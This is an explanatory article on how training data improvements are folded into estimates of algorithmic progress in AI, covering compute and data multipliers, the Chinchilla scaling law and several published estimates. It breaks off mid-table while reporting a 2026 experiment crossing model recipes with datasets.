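# Training data as a factor in measured algorithmic progress

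## How algorithmic progress is measured and where training data enter

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers first estimated it for image classifiers and later for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is faster than the doubling of hardware about every two years under Moore's law.

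Over that period, researchers found better architectures (the layout of the network) and better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the network's numbers during training). Developers also changed the training data. They now filter web text more heavily, look for better proportions of different sources, and have existing models write new text. Estimates that compare old models with new ones measure the combined effect of all these changes. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, therefore calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer and uses "software progress" to mean better algorithms or better data. Researchers disagree about how much of the total comes from data, partly because of how progress is measured.

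### Compute multipliers and data multipliers

A new training method's compute multiplier is how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same validation loss. Validation loss is the model's average error in predicting text kept out of training, so lower is better. Compute is counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A series of increasingly large training runs with each method gives a curve of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Both curves fall as compute increases, and the new method's curve lies below and to the left of the old one. If the new method reaches a given loss with 10^20 FLOP and the old method needs 3 × 10^20, the compute multiplier is 3.

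Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain and describe how to estimate it. A researcher trains one model without the improvement, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and another with the improvement and the same C. The researcher then estimates C', the compute the unimproved method would need to match the second model's performance, again assuming efficient use. The gain is C'/C. Using the baseline's compute inefficiently would inflate this ratio.

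The multiplier is the same at every loss level if the two curves run parallel, but if they spread apart, it grows with compute, and a single number is accurate only at the point where it was measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the multiplier as a function of compute. They also point out that the multiplier may not exist, because the old method can level off before it reaches the loss in question, however much compute it uses.

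The data multiplier comes from the same graph, but with the number of unique tokens on the horizontal axis. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads as one unit. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), for example, uses a fixed reference method to train a 150-million-parameter model on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million tokens of the target text, keeping the total length of each run constant. It fits a curve to the resulting losses and uses it to estimate how many tokens the reference method would have needed to match any other method. It reports only ratios between methods, because the absolute figure depends heavily on the choice of reference.

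A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. Their best recipe uses much stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages the model from memorizing its training text), larger models, and the averaged predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. The compute gain is not finite, because with so little text the standard recipe starts to overfit as the model grows or makes more passes over the data, and its loss rises before it can match the new recipe's. At a modest compute budget, however, the new recipe might show little or no compute gain, because it uses extra training to save data. The 5.17 figure is extrapolated from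 fitted curves to infinitely many models of infinite size.

### The Chinchilla law

Much of this literature leans on one formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the final losses as

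L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they built to test their conclusions.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because the preceding words rarely determine the next word. A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to capture all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. Because the terms are added together, enlarging the model reduces only A/N^a. Once that term is close to zero, further growth barely lowers the loss, and the loss due to limited data remains.

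Compute enters through C = 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass that computes the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this shortcut against a full count for six model sizes and found the two within 10 percent of each other. With C fixed, a larger model must make do with fewer tokens, and the formula gives the best split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra: when a and b are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with compute. The usual rule of thumb is about 20. (Some estimates count the move to this ratio, from models too large for the text they trained on, as algorithmic progress in its own right.)

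The formula holds only if every token is new, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived its data term for a model that sees each data point once, which they called the "infinite data regime". In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) stress that this greatly restricts the formula's use, since ten billion tokens used once and one billion used ten times give the same D. Even Chinchilla did not fully meet the condition. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, it was trained on its main web collection 1.24 times and on Wikipedia 3.4 times, though Wikipedia made up only 1 percent of the mixture. Researchers have since proposed versions that discount repeated tokens or add a penalty for overfitting.

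The formula's constants are also in doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and Gundlach and colleagues use the same values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that Hoffmann's constants fit them poorly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, with a large standard error on B. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts larger runs poorly from smaller ones, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. The formula is therefore safer to use for showing how data and compute trade off than for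 forecasting a particular loss.

### Comparing models that learned from different text

Suppose one developer trains a model on web pages and another trains one on computer code, and each reports the loss on held-out text of the kind it trained on. The code model will very likely have the lower loss because code is more predictable, so the lower loss would not show that it is the better model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a single model, Chinchilla, on 19 kinds of text and measured its error in bits per byte, which allows for differences in how models split text into tokens. It scored 0.337 on code from GitHub, 0.476 on legal opinions and 1.111 on a set of mathematics exercises. This threefold difference is far larger than the differences between competing models on most of the texts.

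Changing the training text changes E in the formula, and probably the other constants too. Gundlach and colleagues list published values of E from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of web text. They ran no experiments on datasets, partly because loss is relative to the dataset.

Testing both models on the same text makes their losses comparable. Ho and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have long used to test language models. But a ranking based on one text may not hold on others. Jurassic-1, a 2021 model with more than twice Chinchilla's parameters, did worse than Chinchilla on most of the texts on which Hoffmann and colleagues could compare them, but better on mathematics exercises and a collection of technical chat logs. If either of those had been the shared text, Jurassic-1 would have ranked as the more advanced model. By the same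 logic, a developer who adds encyclopedia-like text to the training set should expect a larger measured gain on Wikipedia than on chat logs.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to how well a model performs language tasks, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes. Many researchers therefore use benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks with known answers that any model can attempt regardless of its training data. But benchmarks favor models trained on data that resemble the test. Davidson and colleagues studied a language model that had been trained further on carefully cleaned scientific and technical text. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science and technology benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks, although the dataset and the cleaning were the same. These are rough figures derived from other groups' published results, but rounding cannot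 explain the gap between them. An Epoch AI post argues that benchmark-based estimates also overstate progress if developers aim synthetic text at particular tasks and the gains do not carry over to other uses. The post's guess is that the overstatement is modest, because models do generalize to some extent.

Data multipliers derived from accuracy scores are also imprecise. *q0* (2026), a paper on training for many passes over a small dataset, converts average accuracy on three benchmarks into data multipliers by finding how many tokens a reference model needed for the same score. With 100 million tokens, its baseline reaches a multiplier of about 12.2 and its largest variant about 16.0. Those two points are about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy apart on the reference curve, and the reference accuracy does not rise between 1.0 and 1.2 billion tokens. A little noise in the scores could therefore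 change such a multiplier substantially.

### What "better data" can mean

People who say that data have improved may have any of several changes in mind, and the changes enter the measurement in different places.

Sometimes they mean more data, which is a larger D in the formula. A larger D reduces the loss, but each extra token also takes compute, so adding data does not by itself move the curve on the graph. It matters for the compute multiplier when it lets a developer avoid a bad split between model size and tokens, or avoid repeating text.

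Filtering out spam, duplicates and garbled pages leaves fewer tokens, but the model learns more from each one. The example below treats filtering as multiplying D by some factor, which may be too simple. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which higher-quality data favored fewer tokens per parameter, so cleaning may also change the formula's constants.

A developer can also change the mixture, meaning the share of the training set that comes from each source. In Chinchilla's training set, 45 percent of the tokens came from the main web collection, 30 percent from books and 4 percent from GitHub. For Gopher, the earlier and larger model that Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with, the shares were 48, 27 and 3 percent. The difference is small, but even this well-known comparison did not hold the data entirely constant. A new mixture, even one with no better documents,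 makes the model better at some texts and often worse at others, so the mixture's measured value depends most on the choice of test.

Finally, the data may be newly generated, usually by another model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) considers developers who have only a fraction of the human-written text they need, such as 0.8 billion tokens for a 400-million-parameter model that would ideally get 8 billion. The paper compares each method with a model trained entirely on unique tokens, which is a sensible way to test whether generated text can replace human-written text. Generated text also makes compute harder to account for. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 from training a small model on explanations written by a larger one, using about 2.5 percent of the small model's original training compute. The 2.5 percent covers the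 small model's extra training but not the compute already used to train the larger model.

### One innovation, with and without room for more data

The Chinchilla formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, shows how much the treatment of data can change a compute multiplier. If an innovation, such as a better filter, makes each token count as two, D in the formula becomes 2D.

If more data is available, the old method can match the new one by training the same model on twice as many new tokens. Since C = 6ND, this doubles the compute, so the multiplier is exactly 2. The multiplier is also 2 if both methods use their best split of parameters and tokens, because finding the best split for the new method with budget C is the same problem as finding it for the old method with budget 2C.

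When the data are fixed at 10 billion tokens, each read once, only the model can grow. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the model term is 0.448, and the data term is 0.651 under the old method and 0.536 with the innovation. To close this gap of 0.115, the old method needs a model large enough to lower the model term from 0.448 to 0.333. Because the exponent a is only 0.34, that takes about 2.4 times as many parameters, and so 2.4 times the compute.

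At 5 billion parameters the old method is behind by the same 0.115, but the model term is now only 0.205 and has to fall to 0.090. This takes about 11 times the parameters, or some 56 billion. At 50 billion parameters the whole model term is 0.094, which is less than the shortfall, so even an infinitely large model would not catch up. The same is true at any size above about 27 billion parameters.

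| Parameters | Compute with the innovation | Multiplier if data can grow | Multiplier if data stay at 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 2 | about 2.4 |
| 5 billion | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 | about 11 |
| 50 billion | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 | no finite amount |

If an innovation makes each parameter count as two, the old method can always match it with a model twice the size on the same tokens, so the innovation's compute multiplier is 2 in every row and both columns. Its data multiplier falls as model size increases. With model size held constant, the old method would need about 1.7 times the tokens at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.3 times at 5 billion and 1.1 times at 50 billion. The innovation that doubles the worth of each token has a data multiplier of 2 throughout.

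These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the values in the fixed-data column are about 2.1, about 7.5 and again no finite amount, so the numbers change but the pattern does not. The bottom row is the least reliable. It has 0.2 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left runs with fewer than 0.4 out of their fit because the formula described them badly. A real developer short of text would also train on it more than once, which the formula cannot account for and which would probably lower the larger multipliers.

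Ho and colleagues use the same approach to estimate historical progress. They let "effective data" and "effective parameters" grow by a constant percentage each year and add the two growth rates to get the growth of effective compute. This always counts a doubling of effective data as a doubling of compute, which is correct as long as developers can find more text. When a developer cannot, an innovation that doubles effective data is worth a different amount, and for a large model it is worth far more than a doubling of compute.

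## What estimates from past models hold fixed

Historical estimates of algorithmic progress compare models trained years apart. Early work on image classifiers kept both the training data and the test the same, so better data could not contribute to the measured gain. Work on language models kept the test the same but let the training data vary. The most recent estimates put many tests on one scale and compare models that differ in almost everything else.

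### Image classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs with a standard training set of about 1.28 million images and a standard test. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the algorithmic efficiency of neural networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, on the same dataset. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models with few changes to the settings. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. They also found a faster fall in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) matched a 2014 model on an English–French benchmark with 61 times less compute.

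Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, held even more constant. He gave a 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits a modern loss function, optimizer and regularization, without adding training data or parameters. Its error rate fell by 60 percent. Better methods can achieve a lot with the same data, at least on these older and smaller problems.

However, the factor of 44 depends on the choice of AlexNet as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 5.4 months at 84 percent and only 0.7 months at 88 percent. An old network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one. Differences in training data may also affect the comparison at the hardest targets. One of the best models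 of 2021 reached about 87 percent without additional training images, so some of the models above that level probably used more images.

Erdil and Besiroglu ran no new training. They extended an existing collection of 124 published models and fitted a formula to the reported results:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a1 + a2 × (year − 2012) + a3 × log(compute)

D = b1 + b2 × (year − 2012) + b3 × log(training images)

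Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, even when the other is plentiful. The constants a2 and b2 represent algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement that comes with a later date when compute and the number of images stay the same.

The test is always ImageNet, but the training set varies, and the formula includes only its size. If a developer cleans up the labels, or collects photographs that look more like those in the test, accuracy rises without an increase in the number of images. The fit then attributes the improvement to the year, so it counts as algorithmic progress.

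Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the total gain among compute, data and algorithms. Suppose one starts with AlexNet's year, compute and number of images and replaces them one at a time with those of a later model. The credit each factor gets depends on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over all six orders. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a large transformer for images, compute accounts for 44.4 percent of the improvement, algorithms for 43.7 percent and the larger number of images for 11.9 percent. Between AlexNet and ResNet50, which had the same number of training images, algorithms account for 64.9 percent and compute for the rest. Across all the pairs of models, algorithms' share ranges from about 25 to 71 percent.

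The fit also suggests that innovations in image classification reduced the need for compute much more than the need for data. They halved the compute requirement about every nine months (95 percent interval: about 4 to 25 months), while their effect on the data requirement was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 43.7 percent attributed to algorithms between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, 38.3 points come from saving compute and 5.4 from saving data. The data figure is less certain. With so few models, the fit sometimes gave unrealistic values for the effect of more data, so Erdil and Besiroglu added a statistical assumption that pulls the estimates toward zero. This assumption has the most influence on the data estimates, because the evidence for them is weakest.

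### Language models tested on the same text

Ho and colleagues took this approach to language models. They gathered results for over 400 models on the Penn Treebank or on either of two collections of Wikipedia passages (WikiText), and had enough information to use 231 of the models. They fitted the Chinchilla law to these results, with effective parameters and effective data that grow every year. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, each test text has its own constants A and B, but the rates of progress are the same for all three texts.

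The halving time of about eight months is a rounded figure, and the two versions of the paper give different estimates. In the preprint, the preferred formula gives 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for the preferred formula, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the results of many formulas gives 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5, which they call a 90 percent interval in the abstract and a 95 percent interval in the body.

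Small differences in the halving time produce very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, the result of halving every 7.5 months for nine years. Halving every 8.4 months would give about 7,400 times, and every 6.1 months about 210,000 times. The ends of the preprint's interval correspond to gains of roughly 190 times and 17 million times.

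Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 estimate. They don't directly observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their dataset, and they note that some innovations help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to reconstruct a gain of about this size and traced most of it to changes whose benefit grows with compute. As a rougher check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models with about the same loss as one of three reference models and tracked how the compute required fell. The halving time was 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 with GPT-2 and 6.9 with Gopher, so the result depends on the choice of target, as it did for ImageNet.

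The preprint estimates that switching to the transformer was worth about 7 times more compute, and the conference version puts it at nearly 10 times. On a logarithmic scale, this one innovation accounts for a fifth or slightly more of the whole gain. The rest covers every other change over those years, including changes to the training text.

### How better data become "algorithms"

The test text in this study stays the same, but the training text varies. Many of the early models trained only on the benchmark's own training portion, which is very similar to the test text. Later models generally trained on much larger collections, most of which included Wikipedia. The formula includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. If removing spam from a web collection lowers a model's loss with the same number of parameters and tokens, the improvement appears in the fit as growth in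 effective data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate covers both better algorithms and better data, and that they cannot separate the two.

One experiment they cite gives an idea of how large the effect of data can be. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of text. When that text included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, the model's perplexity on WikiText was 5.59 instead of 8.27. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by around 10 percent. At that rate, it would take almost four years of progress to match the drop from 8.27 to 5.59, which came entirely from a change in the data.

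Ho and colleagues expect this effect to have little influence on their overall result. Most of their models are later, broadly trained ones, and they think the problem mainly affects a few models, such as GPT-2, from the period when developers had moved to large-scale pretraining but did not yet commonly include Wikipedia. This is a reasonable answer for a one-time change, but it doesn't address filtering that improves a little every year, because a steady trend in data quality can't be distinguished from a steady trend in algorithms.

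The test also varies somewhat, even though its text stays the same. Moving from whole words to pieces of words can reduce perplexity by about 30 percent with the same architecture. Models also came to use more of the preceding text when predicting each word, and by a rough calculation, the resulting yearly drop in loss was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Some of that drop is real progress, since new methods made longer contexts practical. Ho and colleagues judge that changes in how researchers run the tests are too small to explain a fall in perplexity of 10 percent a year.

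### The unstable split between data and parameters

The formula has separate rates of progress for data and parameters, which might seem to show how much of the gain came from each. The preprint's central estimates imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters only about every twelve years. Nearly all the progress would then consist of getting more out of a given amount of text. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues left parameter efficiency out of their table of contributions because its share was almost always zero.

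This would be expected if better data had driven most of the gain, but the evidence for it is weak. In the preprint, the intervals for both rates include zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, higher rates for data came with lower rates for parameters, and vice versa. Only the combined rate was reasonably stable. A post from Epoch AI, by one of the paper's authors, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters.

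Estimates of algorithmic progress can also depend heavily on how training data is defined. Ho and colleagues' main estimate uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model passes over it. When they instead counted all tokens seen in training, including repeats, the central estimate for parameter efficiency became negative, which would imply that newer models use their parameters less efficiently. The halving time for compute fell to 3.5 months when they dropped the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes, and rose to 9.1 months when they assumed a single pass for those models. The first figure has an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months, so the two do not really conflict.

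Erdil and Besiroglu's formula distinguishes data from compute, while Ho and colleagues' distinguishes data from parameters, so the same innovation could fall into different categories. The results therefore also don't show that innovations save compute in image classification and data in language modeling.

### Estimates from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability rating and each benchmark has a difficulty rating. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent on it, and a more capable model is expected to score higher. Researchers can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as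 results from other models connect them.

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they use the relation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much capability improves with more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of models released by Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The four models within each family share the same algorithms and data, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. This is the one step in the recent estimates that clearly holds training data fixed. With k in hand, they worked out b for each model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable models of their time.

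The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the training data can change completely from one model family to the next, and any improvement in the data raises b. The result also depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and LLaMA 3.1, with its lower k, gives 20. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

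*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher estimate. It draws a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. The higher figure relies on subjective weights. Scher gives more weight to higher capability levels, partly because developers now seldom build or test weak models, leaving gaps in the recent data. One reader argued in the comments that the figure is too high, partly because developers have tuned later models more closely to benchmarks.

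Extrapolating from a few models can produce strange results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to a more than 200-million-fold gain in a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model to estimate that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year. Epoch AI includes their estimate in a table of published figures. The table below gives each estimate as a yearly factor, with intervals in parentheses.

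| Estimate | Training data | Test | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Same images | ImageNet | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Size counted, content varies | ImageNet | 2.5 (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Size counted, content varies | WikiText and Penn Treebank | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same within the families used to estimate k, otherwise varies | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6 (1 to 50) |
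| Scher | Varies | Several levels of capability | 16 to 60 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Varies | A measure of capability | 3 (2 to 40) |

The lowest figure in the table comes from the only estimate that held the training data fixed. The difference between that figure and the others does not isolate the contribution of data, because the estimates also differ in period, field and target. No study of language models is quite equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's, although contests in which everyone trains on the same dataset come close.

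In Epoch AI's post, the author's best guess is a factor of 10 a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The post also makes a simple comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year, but here too data and algorithms changed together.

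### Differences between developers

All these fits to past models share another problem, which Parker Whitfill raised about the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues let the quality of methods depend only on the date, so they in effect assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill argued this could make the estimate much too high or much too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

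The direction of the error depends on which laboratories have the better methods. Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year, and the one with ten times the compute also has better algorithms and cleaner data. If half of its lead comes from the algorithms and data, a fit that credits the whole lead to compute makes compute look twice as effective as it is. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement over the years to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If the laboratories with less compute have the more efficient methods, perhaps because they have to economize, the estimate is too high.

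In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated k within a single family of models. Doing so avoids much of this problem, because one developer trained the whole family with the same methods, but the estimate is based on twelve models from one company.

### Distilled models and synthetic text

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. As with generated text, the usual compute count leaves out the larger model's compute, so an estimate that includes distilled models will count that compute's contribution as algorithmic progress.

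Ho and colleagues try to prevent this in both papers. In 2024 they excluded models trained by distillation, models that look up text while making predictions, and models compressed after training. In 2025 they again excluded distilled models and named large amounts of synthetic text as a similar concern. But neither paper describes a rule for removing models trained on synthetic text, so a model trained partly on a larger model's output could remain in the sample if its developer did not describe it as distilled. Distillation in the narrow sense cannot explain the factors of 3 and 6 that the two papers report, but synthetic text could still account for part of the factor of 6.

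## The view that better data account for most of the gain

Estimates from past models count better training data as algorithmic progress because they cannot separate the two. Some researchers think that most of the measured gain comes from training on better text, and that model recipes have changed fairly little in recent years.

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in an August 2025 essay that better data account for most of the gain. Epoch AI's post on software progress calls his argument the best one for this view. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything else. Millidge would divide it into compute, algorithms and data.

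### Few large changes to models

Millidge could think of only two recent algorithmic changes with a very large effect, and both depend on having the right data. One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The other is mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text after the main pretraining run. He also lists minor improvements, including QK norm, which keeps attention scores stable, and perhaps the newer optimizer Muon, but thinks better data had a far larger effect than most of them.

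Millidge compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs much better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. However, training a model of the same size on more data takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. Millidge believes that no realistic amount of extra compute would close the gap if a model were trained on text like Llama 2's, but he offers no calculation.

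Developers tend to improve their data and increase their compute at the same time. Millidge expects that a model with GPT-4's size and number of training tokens would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it had learned from GPT-3's kind of text. No developer has released such a model, so observers may credit scale with improvements that came from data.

He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but it is little evidence of how much pretraining compute the data saves. Much of the money goes to post-training, which the historical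 estimates only partly cover.

### How better text could save compute

Millidge explains the mechanism in a later essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). A model learns the most common patterns in its training text first and moves on to rarer ones if it has enough parameters and data. The patterns needed for advanced mathematics or AI research are rare in an unfiltered crawl of the web, so a model must be very large and train on a great deal of text to learn many of them. It will learn the styles of internet forums, celebrity gossip and the news long before that.

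If a developer trains mostly on the kind of text the model should be able to write, the useful patterns are common and even a small model learns them early. Millidge thinks this is a large part of why today's small models can outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. He agrees that better architectures, better optimizers and longer training also helped.

The argument assumes that text that is hard for people is not especially hard for a model to learn. Millidge holds that transformers can learn almost any kind of text without training on easier material first. He notes that good models often have lower loss on difficult mathematics and code than on ordinary web pages, because such text has a predictable structure. The Chinchilla results given earlier fit this claim for code, where the model's error was low, but its error on mathematics exercises was about three times as high.

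On this account, as Millidge accepts, data are better or worse only for a particular set of skills. He suspects that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. He compares the recent gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, because newer models have had much more preparation for the kinds of questions on the tests. He considers the tested skills the ones that matter, but the gain from data will look much smaller on a test that resembles ordinary web text.

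This makes his claim hard to compare with the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. A dataset full of worked mathematics problems could greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting newspaper articles. Better data could therefore account for most of the improvement on benchmarks but less of the improvement in loss.

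Millidge acknowledged that he was writing from experience and had presented no detailed evidence. He saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more in 2025, as developers adopted Muon and larger architectural changes. To settle the question, he suggested training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on data from each year, using the same compute each time. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets would matter more than the recipes.

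### Whether the numbers add up

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 estimates, finds the data explanation plausible because the measured gains seem too large for the changes in algorithms. In the Epoch AI post, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. His best guess is that training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, which would be a millionfold gain over six years. DeepSeek-V3's architecture differs from GPT-2's in that it sends each token through only some parts of the network and handles attention and word order differently. But Ho doubts that such changes could make training a million times more efficient.

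Ho finds Millidge's argument strongest on synthetic data and distillation, which rely on larger models whose compute isn't counted. He also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explain this more easily than innovations that help only with more compute.

However, Ho is not convinced that better data account for most of the gain. Estimates that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text, including his own, still found fast progress, and even a threefold gain each year would compound to about 730-fold over six years. He concludes that data quality and innovations whose benefit grows with compute both matter, but that neither clearly explains the whole gain.

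*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds an argument based on how quickly developers catch up with their rivals. According to Epoch AI, open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that is behind can train on a rival's outputs, but it cannot see the rival's training settings or architectural details. If those settings and details were responsible for most of the progress, catching up should take longer. This is only indirect evidence, because methods also spread when developers publish papers and researchers change jobs.

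### An experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets

A year after Millidge's essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reported a larger version of the experiment he had suggested. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset.

The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over those years, researchers changed the optimizer, how models represent word order, the normalization that keeps their internal values in range, and the initial values of their parameters, among other things.

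The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with duplicates removed. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which draws on far larger web crawls. Its developers chose the text using a classifier they had trained to predict which pages would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained models with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They gave every model the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), tuned the learning rate, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the effect of chance. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

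Comparing GPT-2's recipe on OpenWebText with OLMo-2's recipe on UltraFineWeb would show only the combined gain from both changes. Testing every recipe on every dataset makes it possible to change one while keeping the other the same.

The compute multiplier for data is again the horizontal distance between two curves, which here plot benchmark score against compute for two datasets used with the same recipe. If training on the 2019 dataset takes 10^19 FLOP to reach some score and training on the 2025 dataset takes 8.3 × 10^17, the multiplier is 12. One could also start from the 2025 dataset's score at 10^19 FLOP, but the 2019 curve would then have to continue to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, well beyond the largest budget in the experiment. The two methods give the same multiplier only if the curves stay the same distance apart.

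At the budget of 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found a gain of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model recipes:

| What changed | Oldest version | Newest version | Compute multiplier, 2019 to 2025 | Average multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
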